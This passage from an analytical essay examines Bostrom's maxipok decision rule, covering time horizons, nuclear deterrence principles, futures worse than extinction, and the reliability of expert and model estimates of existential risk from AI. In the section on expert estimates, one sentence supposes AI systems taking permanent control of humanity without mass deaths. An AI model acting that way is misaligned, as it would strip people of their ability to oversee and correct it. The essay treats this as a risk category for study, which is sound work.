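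The option with the lower h still has the higher survival probability at every finite date, so the chooser could compare the options at some fixed date instead. But the choice of date matters if the risks change over time. Suppose one option carries a 5% risk now and a yearly risk of one in ten thousand afterwards, while another carries no immediate risk but a yearly risk of one in a thousand. After 20 years the survival probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.98. After a century they are about 0.94 and 0.90. They are equal at about 57 years, so maxipok selects the second option with a 50-year horizon and the first with a 60-year horizon.

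Bostrom avoids choosing a date by counting only "premature" extinction, which he defines as extinction before technological maturity. Humanity then has to reach maturity before disaster strikes. Suppose each year brings maturity with probability m, catastrophe with probability h, and otherwise another year of the same. The probability P of reaching maturity first satisfies

P = m + (1 − m − h)P, so P = m / (m + h)

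If m is 0.01, cutting h from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises P from about 0.91 to 0.99. Comparing values of P therefore breaks the tie without requiring anyone to pick a date. P depends only on the ratio of m to h, so doubling the yearly chance of reaching maturity helps as much as halving the yearly risk.

This answers the problem for extinction and stagnation but not for subsequent ruination, because a mature civilization can still lose everything. Bostrom exempts an end imposed by physical limits, such as the heat death of the universe, if humanity has already realized a reasonably large part of its potential. That could take a very long time, because he estimates that a civilization would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. To have a 90% chance of lasting one billion years, it would need a yearly risk of ruin of about one in ten billion.

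The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the risk falls fast enough that the risks over all centuries add up to a finite total. If the risk is 10% this century and halves every century after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. If the risk is instead 10% divided by the number of the century (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on), the risks add up without limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

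Bostrom gives several reasons to expect very low risk after maturity. If humanity had many self-sustaining space colonies, a disaster confined to one planet could not destroy them all. Few dangerous technologies would remain undiscovered, and a mature civilization would be much better at foreseeing threats. These reasons are plausible, but they may not justify expecting a risk as low as one in ten billion. Bostrom himself mentions hostile extraterrestrials as a remaining danger, and distance from Earth would give colonies little protection against a threat that could travel between them.

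David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) examines what happens if existential risk stays high. In its simplest model, every century carries the same risk r, and each century humanity survives adds the same value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if r is 20%. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to 5v, a gain of only one century's value, because the later risks remain. Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high can justify treating its reduction as overwhelmingly important only by assuming a "time of perils", after which risk drops to a very low level. He considers that assumption questionable.

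His argument is about the value of reducing risk, which matters to Bostrom's case for maxipok but not to how the rule ranks options. Even if risk is otherwise a constant 20% per century, halving this century's risk multiplies the chance of lasting 100 centuries by 1.125, from about 2.0 in ten billion to 2.3 in ten billion, and maxipok would rank options by this difference.

The problem is simpler if present choices cannot affect what happens after maturity, as Bostrom roughly believes. Every option that reaches maturity in good condition then has the same chance of avoiding ruination. If that chance is above zero, it multiplies every option's survival probability by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The chooser has to assume that risk eventually falls far enough to keep the chance above zero, but doesn't need to know its exact value.

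### Nuclear war or foreign domination

The assumption that all catastrophes are equally bad has an older parallel in the Cold War debate about nuclear deterrence. In *Some paradoxes of deterrence*, Kavka describes a superpower that believes only the threat of retaliation can prevent nuclear attack or blackmail by its rival. The superpower also knows that retaliation might put enough fallout and sun-blocking dust into the atmosphere to destroy the human race.

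In a companion chapter, which began as a 1980 article, Kavka compares deterrence with unilateral disarmament from a utilitarian point of view. Deterrence carries a smaller risk of the graver disaster, nuclear war, while disarmament carries a greater risk of the lesser one, domination by the rival. He thinks neither standard rule works well for this choice. Calculating expected utility requires numbers that nobody has, and maximin favors disarmament if domination is the worst that can follow from it, no matter how likely disarmament makes domination.

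Kavka instead proposed the disaster avoidance principle for cases where every option threatens disaster and the chooser can rank the probabilities and the disasters but cannot put reliable numbers on either. Under this principle, it is rational to choose the option with the lowest probability of disaster. He concluded that deterrence was permissible. Maxipok has the same form, with existential catastrophe in place of disaster. But Kavka meant his principle for disasters of roughly the same order of magnitude, and Bostrom's rule of thumb does not have this restriction.

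The philosopher Jefferson McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), used a principle that gives priority to the worse disaster and reached a different conclusion. On his view, one policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds only if the increase in probability is not significantly greater than the decrease, and the policy has no other bad effects large enough to cancel the benefit. He thought nuclear war much worse than Soviet domination, mainly because later generations would still exist under domination but might not exist after a war.

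The following probabilities are invented, and treat the two disasters as mutually exclusive.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Disarmament | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Minimizing the total probability of disaster favors deterrence, because the total is 0.12 under deterrence and 0.14 under disarmament. Disarmament lowers the probability of war by seven percentage points and raises that of domination by nine. Under McMahan's principle, the choice depends on whether nine is "significantly greater" than seven. That is a matter of judgment, but he allows a larger increase the more important it is to prevent war. If war is w times as bad as domination, disarmament does less expected harm when 0.07w is greater than 0.09, or when w is above about 1.3. Adding the two probabilities treats war and domination as equally bad (w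 = 1), which hardly anyone in the debate believed.

Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, recalls his earlier claim that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. On that estimate, deterrence would be worth its risks only if it made war fifteen times less likely, and he did not believe that it did.

Kavka's and McMahan's conclusions conflict less than their principles do. In the later version of his argument, Kavka defends a minimal form of deterrence, which he considers far better than what the superpowers were then practicing. McMahan argues only that disarmament combined with nonnuclear defense would be better than existing policy, and he allows that minimal deterrence might be better than both. They could also disagree about the facts. McMahan thought existing policy had a significant probability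 of leading to war within about thirty years, partly because of false alarms and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. He conceded that his argument would be weaker if that probability were very low.

To apply maxipok to the table, the chooser must decide whether domination is an existential catastrophe. An occupation that ended after a few generations would not be. If only war counts, the probability of existential catastrophe is 0.10 under deterrence and 0.03 under disarmament, so maxipok selects disarmament. If domination would become a permanent world tyranny, it counts as fully as extinction. The probabilities are then 0.12 under deterrence and 0.14 under disarmament, so maxipok selects deterrence. Maxipok therefore gives a lesser disaster either no weight or the same weight as extinction, depending on whether it is classed as existential. McMahan's principle has no such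 jump, because he would accept gradually smaller increases in the probability of domination as domination gets worse.

### Futures worse than extinction

Some outcomes may be worse than extinction, such as a permanent regime that keeps most people in misery or a future civilization that contains suffering on an enormous scale. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats suffering catastrophes as a distinct category that overlaps with existential catastrophe. How much worse than extinction a suffering catastrophe would be depends on ethical views that are disputed. Greaves notes that people who give strong priority to reducing suffering may not think premature extinction would be bad at all.

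Suppose extinction is worth 0, an excellent future 100 and a permanent world of torment −1,000. One option has a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise leads to an excellent future. Another has a 1% chance of extinction, an 8% chance of torment and a 91% chance of an excellent future. Maxipok selects the second because 91% is more than 90%, even though its expected value is only 11 and the first option's is 90. Maximin favors the first option, because its worst case is extinction rather than torment, so someone who used maxipok only to break maximin's ties would avoid this mistake. But if the first option also carried even a tiny chance of torment, the worst cases would tie and maxipok would again select the second.

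Even an outcome with great suffering may count as acceptable. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which history continues as before. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, but it is not permanent in the relevant sense, so a definition that requires permanence excludes it. She thinks excluding it might be reasonable, because the case is unrealistic and the definition should direct attention to real dangers. That may be a good policy for a research field, but a decision rule that used this definition would give the suffering no weight if such a case did arise.

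Bostrom saw part of the problem. He denied that reducing existential risk is right by definition, because one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Maxipok can't rank the options in such a case, because catastrophe is certain either way. If the worse catastrophe is slightly less than certain, the rule makes the wrong choice. For example, it favors a 99% chance of permanent torment and a 1% chance of an acceptable future over certain extinction.

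One way to repair the rule is to apply it in stages. The chooser first minimizes the probability of the worst class of catastrophe, then, among options that tie, the probability of the next worst, and so on. This chooser avoids torment in both of these examples. It resembles the extremely risk-averse chooser described earlier, but it compares classes of outcome instead of exact values.

The problem is that exact ties are rare, so the first stage settles almost every choice. An option with a one-in-100,000 chance of torment and a 90% chance of extinction would beat one with a two-in-100,000 chance of torment and a 1% chance of extinction. Humanity also cannot suffer a future of torment if it has no future, so immediate and certain extinction ranks above every option that leaves any chance of torment, however good that option's other prospects. Someone who adopted maxipok to protect humanity's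 future could hardly accept this ranking.

Ignoring small differences in the first stage doesn't solve the problem cleanly. Suppose the chooser disregards differences in the probability of torment below ten in a million, and faces three options:

| Option | Probability of torment | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.30 |
| G | 6 in a million | 0.20 |
| H | 12 in a million | 0.10 |

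G beats F and H beats G, because each time the difference in the probability of torment is small enough to disregard and the risk of extinction is lower. But F beats H, because twelve in a million is too large to disregard, so the preferences are circular. The chooser could instead treat every probability of torment below some cutoff as zero. This removes the circle but makes the choice depend heavily on whether an estimate falls just above or just below the cutoff.

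Weighting the classes avoids these results. The chooser decides how many times worse torment would be than extinction, multiplies the probability of torment by that number, adds the probability of extinction and picks the option with the lowest total. McMahan's principle allows the same kind of exchange between war and domination. The method is equivalent to maximizing expected value with all acceptable outcomes treated as equally good, but it requires a number that maxipok was supposed to make unnecessary. With the values above, torment is 1,100 worse than an excellent future and extinction is 100 worse, so torment has a weight of 11. The option with a 10% chance of extinction then scores 0.10, and the one with an 8% chance of torment scores 0.89.

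## The probabilities the rule needs

Rawls and Gardiner recommend maximin partly because the chooser lacks reliable probabilities, but maxipok needs some of these probabilities to break maximin's ties. A regulator who turned to maximin because nobody could estimate the probability of catastrophe therefore seems unable to use maxipok, and if such an estimate were available, the regulator would have less reason to use maximin.

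The conflict is only partial, because Gardiner's condition also covers people whose probabilities are very insecure. Such a person might refuse to gamble a guaranteed minimum on a shaky estimate, yet still use the estimate when no option guarantees anything. Whether an estimate is reliable enough therefore depends on what the rule uses it for.

### Comparing risks without measuring them

To apply maxipok, a chooser only has to know which option has the lower probability of catastrophe. The choice is the same whether the two probabilities are 1% and 2% or 30% and 60%. Someone maximizing expected value often also needs to know the size of the difference, to weigh it against whatever else the options offer.

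Sometimes the comparison needs no numbers. Suppose scientists could run a dangerous experiment with or without an emergency shut-off, and the shut-off creates no dangers of its own. Every scenario that ends in catastrophe with the shut-off also ends in catastrophe without it, and some do so only without it. The shut-off therefore lowers the risk, whatever the probabilities of the scenarios.

Risks that the options share also drop out, just as a risk of later ruination does if present choices cannot affect it. Suppose an asteroid will destroy humanity with probability b whatever anyone chooses, and each option adds an independent risk r of its own. The survival probability is

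P = (1 − b)(1 − r)

If r is 0.02 for one option and 0.05 for another, the survival probabilities are 0.98 and 0.95 when b is zero, and 0.49 and 0.475 when b is 0.5. The first option has the higher survival probability for any b below 1. People who disagree greatly about humanity's overall prospects can therefore agree on what maxipok recommends.

A background danger does not drop out if the options change it, as when a new technology would protect civilization from an older threat. Suppose the older threat has a probability of 0.10 without the technology and 0.04 with it, and the technology carries its own independent risk r. Building it is safer if

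(1 − r)(1 − 0.04) > 1 − 0.10

which is true when r is below 0.0625. A regulator who could say only that r was somewhere between 0.1% and 3% would have a very poor estimate, but one good enough to settle the choice.

Maxipok requires more accurate estimates as the risks get closer, because any difference, however small, decides the choice. If the true probabilities are 0.0500 and 0.0501, the estimates must be extremely accurate. A mistake would then barely lower the probability of survival, though it could do great harm if the slightly safer option led to a much worse future.

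### When the ranges overlap

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is between 0.05 and 0.20 under option J and between 0.08 and 0.12 under option L. Maxipok favors J if we compare the lower bounds and L if we compare the upper bounds.

A cautious chooser could minimize the upper bound, which selects L. This applies a worst-case rule to probabilities instead of outcomes, so it should appeal to anyone who liked maximin. It also has maximin's main fault. An option whose risk is somewhere between 0 and 0.121 ranks below one whose risk is exactly 0.12, even though the first option's risk could be zero and is at most 0.001 higher than the second's.

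Another response is to suspend judgment unless one option is safer for every combination of probabilities in the two ranges. Neither J nor L passes this test. Unlike an ordinary tie, this result can remain even if one option becomes slightly safer. If J's range improved to between 0.04 and 0.19, the ranges would still overlap, so the chooser would still have no verdict and Maxipok would have failed as a tie-breaker.

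The chooser could instead use a best guess, averaging the probabilities according to how plausible each one is. The midpoints of the ranges are 0.125 for J and 0.10 for L, which favors L. But suppose the chooser is 70% confident that J's risk is 0.05 and otherwise thinks it is 0.20. J's average risk is then 0.095, so J is better. With 60% confidence, J's average risk is 0.11, so L is better. J is better only if that confidence is above two-thirds, and the ranges don't determine how confident the chooser should be.

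Two ranges can also overlap even when it is clear which option is safer. Suppose one option has a risk of x and another a risk of x + 0.01, where x is an unknown number between 0.05 and 0.20. The ranges are almost identical, but the first option is safer for every value of x. Estimating each risk separately would obscure this, so it is better to estimate the difference directly.

Under complete ignorance, the probability of existential catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 1 for every option. The options then have the same upper and lower bounds, and a best guess that treats them alike gives them all the same probability. Maxipok cannot break the tie between worst cases because the probabilities are tied too. The rule can therefore help only people who are partly ignorant and have at least insecure probabilities.

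### Reasonable credence and flawed analyses

Bostrom thought that people could assign probabilities even without statistics. He defined the probability of a catastrophe roughly as the credence, or degree of belief, that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In his example, a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. It is unsafe in the sense that matters for your decision, even if there is no lion.

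Nick Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. He added that these figures relied heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable estimate might be substantially higher or lower.

This account gives a good reason not to treat an unmeasured risk as zero. It is less helpful when there is no safe alternative. Someone who can stay outside the cave doesn't need to know how likely the lion is, but the definition doesn't help someone who must choose between two caves to shelter from a deadly storm and has no information about either. Two reasonable people might also have different credences on the same evidence.

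Bostrom also argued that a credence should allow for mistakes in the analysis behind it. He drew on Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who distinguish errors of theory, of modeling and of calculation. If X is the catastrophe, its probability is

Pr(X) = Pr(sound) × Pr(X | sound) + Pr(flawed) × Pr(X | flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the analysis. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the figure in the analysis.

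*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 study of how courts might handle such risks, recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing a possible disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The study suggests allowing for a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred that the safety assessment is mistaken, based partly on evidence that about one in ten articles in two elite journals had flawed statistical results. This allowance limits how much reassurance the assessment can give, but it is not the probability of disaster, because a mistaken assessment can still reach the right conclusion. If the chance of an error is one in a hundred and the chance of disaster given an error is one in a million, the total is one in a hundred million, and most of the difficulty lies in justifying the one-in-a-million figure.

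Ord and his coauthors acknowledge that their argument might be flawed, and consider a 90% chance that people should accept the safety reports at face value. In the collider example, this would reduce the total risk from one in a hundred million to one in a billion, still far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Allowing for error can change which option maxipok selects. Consider two experiments with these invented figures:

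| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the analysis is sound | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the analysis is flawed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk if the analysis is flawed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Total risk | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |

The first experiment is ten thousand times safer according to the analyses alone, but the second is about nine times safer once the chance of error is included. Including that chance can also lower a risk estimate. If a model puts a risk at 10%, but there is an even chance that the model is wrong and the risk would then be 4%, the overall risk is 7%.

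### What experts estimate

Researchers have collected many estimates of existential risk from AI. One of the most ambitious efforts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and is described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Experts on dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

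The institute later arranged for 22 people who disagreed about AI to work through the question together. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, which 2,778 AI researchers answered. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the method, published in October 2025,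 still described the results as forthcoming.

The sample may not be representative. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined to take part because many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited responded, so the result could be badly off if worried researchers were much more or much less likely to respond than others.

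The answer clearly depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at an event at Harvard answered a slightly modified version of the question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced a good deal since the researchers were surveyed.

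The most recent panel figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to question the same experts repeatedly. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The ninth round, held in May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities under two scenarios for progress up to 2030:

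| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

These figures don't measure existential risk as maxipok defines it. Humanity could recover from losing 10% of its population, so most such disasters would not be existential. AI systems might also take permanent control without killing many people, which would be an existential catastrophe that the questions about death tolls don't cover. The 2023 question comes closer because it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, though it sets no time limit.

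Estimates can also agree without being accurate. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than the researchers'. But 18% of the models' explanations cited surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have already written. A regulator who counted them as 241 additional opinions would be counting some human opinions again.

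### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic and think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

Insurers justify their estimates with past cases, such as accidents involving similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which people have proposed as comparisons, give little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A trend in deaths from AI would not help either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few deaths to establish a good trend, and that any trend would describe current systems, not the future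 ones that worry people.

A forecaster could instead derive the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship between impact size and frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

That leaves personal judgment, backed by the forecaster's record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that we can learn very little from a record about how someone handles tiny probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first came out ahead on a standard scoring rule.

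That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and luck on the other questions cancels. About 100,000 questions are then enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event that rare. A test could therefore detect exaggerated small risks in principle, but it would not show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to human extinction.

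Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up, because one common rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to a rare event that then happens. Someone whose estimate is a wide range does best by reporting the average of the range, which may be far above its middle. Reporting the average is not a problem for maxipok, though, because a chooser with a best guess should use the average.

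Journalists have made the same criticism. After Anthropic's head of alignment science gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within a decade, Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that data do not support.

Besides questioning the accuracy of such forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that acts on a probability must be able to explain it. They don't object to forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

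Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that assigning probabilities to rare or unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman disclosed working for the forecasting site Metaculus. Numerical forecasts make it possible to check who has been right about AI so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one group's median predictions for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of that group also gave more than a 10% chance that AI at a high human level would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy is evidence that they understand how quickly AI is improving, which matters to the risk, but it doesn't test their views about what very capable systems would do.

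Governments could also do without single probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) accepts that experts' subjective assessments may be the best evidence available, but recommends other tools for expressing uncertainty about AI. Someone who used maxipok with such tools would often face the same problem as with J and L, where the ranges overlap and there is no agreed way to choose between the options.

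Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. Their claim compares the probability of survival under two policies, which is all that maxipok requires. They may have good grounds for it, but then they agree that people can sometimes judge which policy is safer without a trustworthy estimate of the risk under either. If nobody can make such judgments, their claim fails, as do all other claims about which policy is safer.

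### Levels and differences

Most of these studies collected estimates of how large the risk is, not of how much any decision would change it. In the 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey, each person gave one overall probability, which includes their guess about what governments and companies will do. For example, one respondent may say 5% because governments will probably impose strict controls, and think the risk would be 30% without them, while another may say 5% and think controls would make no difference.

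A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised this problem using the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found one heading for Earth and engineers were sure to divert it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but the engineers would still need to divert it. The reader thought the problem was harder for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of their ordinary business, so there is no clear baseline without safety work. Maxipok doesn't need such a baseline, because it compares available policies with each other, and each can include whatever safety work companies would do under it.

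The 2026 panel comes closer by asking about slow and rapid progress separately. It is tempting to read the results as showing that slowing AI down would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2100 from 10% to 2%, but the scenarios are not policies. Suppose advanced AI is either easy or hard to build, with equal probability. Progress is rapid in 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, and otherwise slow. Suppose also that the risk is 11% if AI is easy to build and 1% if it is hard, however fast progress is before 2030. A forecaster who believed all this would give exactly the panel's figures:

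Pr(catastrophe | rapid) = 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.10

Pr(catastrophe | slow) = 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.02

Yet in this example slowing progress would not reduce the risk at all, because slow progress would only be a sign that AI was hard to build. The panel's experts probably didn't think this, since both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. That is a reason to expect some effect from a slowdown, but we can't tell from the figures how much of the eight-point gap it accounts for. Estimates for an actual pause would need to separate the effect of slowing down from what slow progress indicates about the difficulty of building AI.

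Other surveys have asked about policy without asking how much the risk differs between policies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of the national security practitioners it surveyed put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. They compared the risk with a threshold, not with the risk of letting another country lead. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some of them may have judged that this would make catastrophe less likely, but others could have favored it because of concerns about jobs or misinformation.

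Unreliable estimates can still rank two policies correctly if they exaggerate both risks by the same factor. Suppose forecasters exaggerate every risk from AI tenfold. Two policies with estimated AI risks of 10% and 5% then have true risks of 1% and 0.5%, and the second is still safer. But if the 5% is instead a risk of nuclear war that forecasters have estimated correctly, the true risks are 1% and 5%, and the first policy is safer. The bias that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect therefore matters most when a regulator must weigh a danger from AI against another kind of danger that AI might help avert.

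Forecasters who disagree about the level of risk might still agree about how an action would change it. One who puts the risk at 20% and another who puts it at 0.12% could both think that a particular safeguard would reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates of such changes for epidemics, which would usually fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Its median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic caused by people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired certain capabilities. The study also covers the effect of safeguards, which governments and companies can choose.

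Comparing medians from separate questions could still mislead. Suppose three experts estimate the risk under two policies:

| Expert | Risk under first policy | Risk under second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |

Two of the three experts think the first policy is safer, and it has the lower average risk, 8.7% against 12%. But its median risk is higher, 5% against 4%, so a regulator who looked only at the medians would choose the second. To find out which policy to choose under maxipok, researchers would have to ask each expert about both policies and keep each expert's two answers together.

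## When the rule agrees with expected value and when it does not

Maxipok and expected value can favor different options even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate. Maxipok is equivalent to maximizing expected value when every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every catastrophe is worth 0, because an option's expected value is then P, its probability of an acceptable outcome. Any other pair of values ranks the options in the same order, as long as acceptable outcomes are worth more than catastrophes. For example, if every acceptable outcome is worth 500 and every catastrophe −20, the expected value is 520P − 20, which increases with P.

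The two rules can agree even if acceptable futures differ in value, as almost everyone thinks they do. When catastrophe is worth 0, expected value is P × K, so the rules agree whenever K is the same for every option. Suppose two policies differ only in how well they protect Earth from asteroids. Under both, a civilization that survives has a one-in-three chance of a future worth 20 and otherwise gets one worth 100. K is then about 73 for both policies, and the one with the better asteroid defense is the better choice under both rules. The rules also agree if the safer option has the higher K, so they can conflict only if it has the lower K.

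### Safety against speed

Bostrom's reason for looking only at P comes from a comparison between safety and speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) began with the lives lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so if each life lasts a century, every second of delay means about 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives. Bostrom gave the figure as over ten trillion, and estimated about 10²⁹ lives a second for minds running on computers.

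Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though they seem to favor speed. Extinction would lose all of those lives, not just the few seconds' worth lost in a short delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically hasten or delay settlement by years or decades. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

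He didn't spell out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the period in which people could live in a settled universe lasts T years and every year has the same value. A delay of d years leaves T − d of them. If the delay raises the survival probability from P to P + Δ, it breaks even when

(P + Δ)(T − d) = P × T, so d = ΔT / (P + Δ)

Since P + Δ cannot exceed 1, d is at least Δ × T. If T is a billion years and Δ is 0.01, this minimum is 10 million years. If P also starts at 0.90, d is about 11 million years.

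A ten-year delay, by contrast, lowers K by only one part in 100 million. If options differ only in safety and speed, K is nearly constant, so the chooser can compare survival probabilities alone. Bostrom wrote that, for a utilitarian, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!"

He exaggerated a little when he added that even the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. If T is a billion years, reducing risk by one in a trillion justifies a delay of only about nine hours. But he was right by a wide margin for any reduction large enough to notice.

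A more important gap in the argument is that it considers whether and when settlement happens, but not how good life is afterwards. A delay removes a few years from a very long future, but a permanent change in the quality of life affects every year of it, as extinction does. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the total value of the future as its average value per year multiplied by its duration. A lasting 1% improvement in the average is therefore worth 1% of the total, as much as 10 million years out of a billion. Bostrom gave a good reason to think that K hardly depends on speed, but that reason doesn't extend to other factors.

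### What the comparison assumes

Bostrom addressed standard utilitarians, who add up value across people (totalism), count a benefit equally whenever it occurs (no discounting) and value a 1% chance of a good future 1% as much as the future itself (risk neutrality). The comparison between safety and speed depends much more on some of these assumptions than on others.

Discounting makes a huge difference. If value counts for less the later it comes, at a constant rate δ per year, a delay of d years multiplies the value of the future by exp(−δd). The break-even delay becomes

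d = (1/δ) × ln((P + Δ)/P)

With δ at 1% per year, raising P from 0.90 to 0.91 is worth a delay of about 1.1 years instead of 11 million. Ord rejects this kind of discounting. One good reason economists discount money is that people in the future will probably be richer and gain less from each dollar, but this reason doesn't apply to value itself. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

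Someone who agrees with Ord can still get a short break-even delay if existential risk never falls. Each year of waiting then adds another chance that humanity dies out first, so a constant yearly risk acts as a discount rate in the formula. With the constant 20% risk per century that Thorstad considered, the break-even delay is only about five years.

Totalism matters less to this comparison than to Bostrom's larger claim that reducing existential risk should come before other ways of doing good. Average utilitarians judge a world by the average welfare of everyone in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1. Raising them all to 2 brings the average to 2, but adding any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5 cannot bring it above 1.5. An average utilitarian could therefore prefer helping people alive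 now to securing an enormous future.

But an average over everyone also includes people and animals that the choice doesn't affect, such as those who lived in the past and any that live on other planets. If there are N of them with an average welfare of z, then adding n people with a welfare of w changes the average by

n(w − z) / (N + n)

While n is much smaller than N, the change in the average is almost proportional to n. The average utilitarian then cares about numbers much as a totalist does, if the new people are better off than the existing average. Tarsney and Thomas prove results of this kind for a wide range of theories and argue that the unaffected population is, at a minimum, substantially larger than the present human population. If the future population were far larger than N, the change would level off near w − z, and further growth would hardly matter. Delay would then matter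 even less, so this would not count against putting safety before speed.

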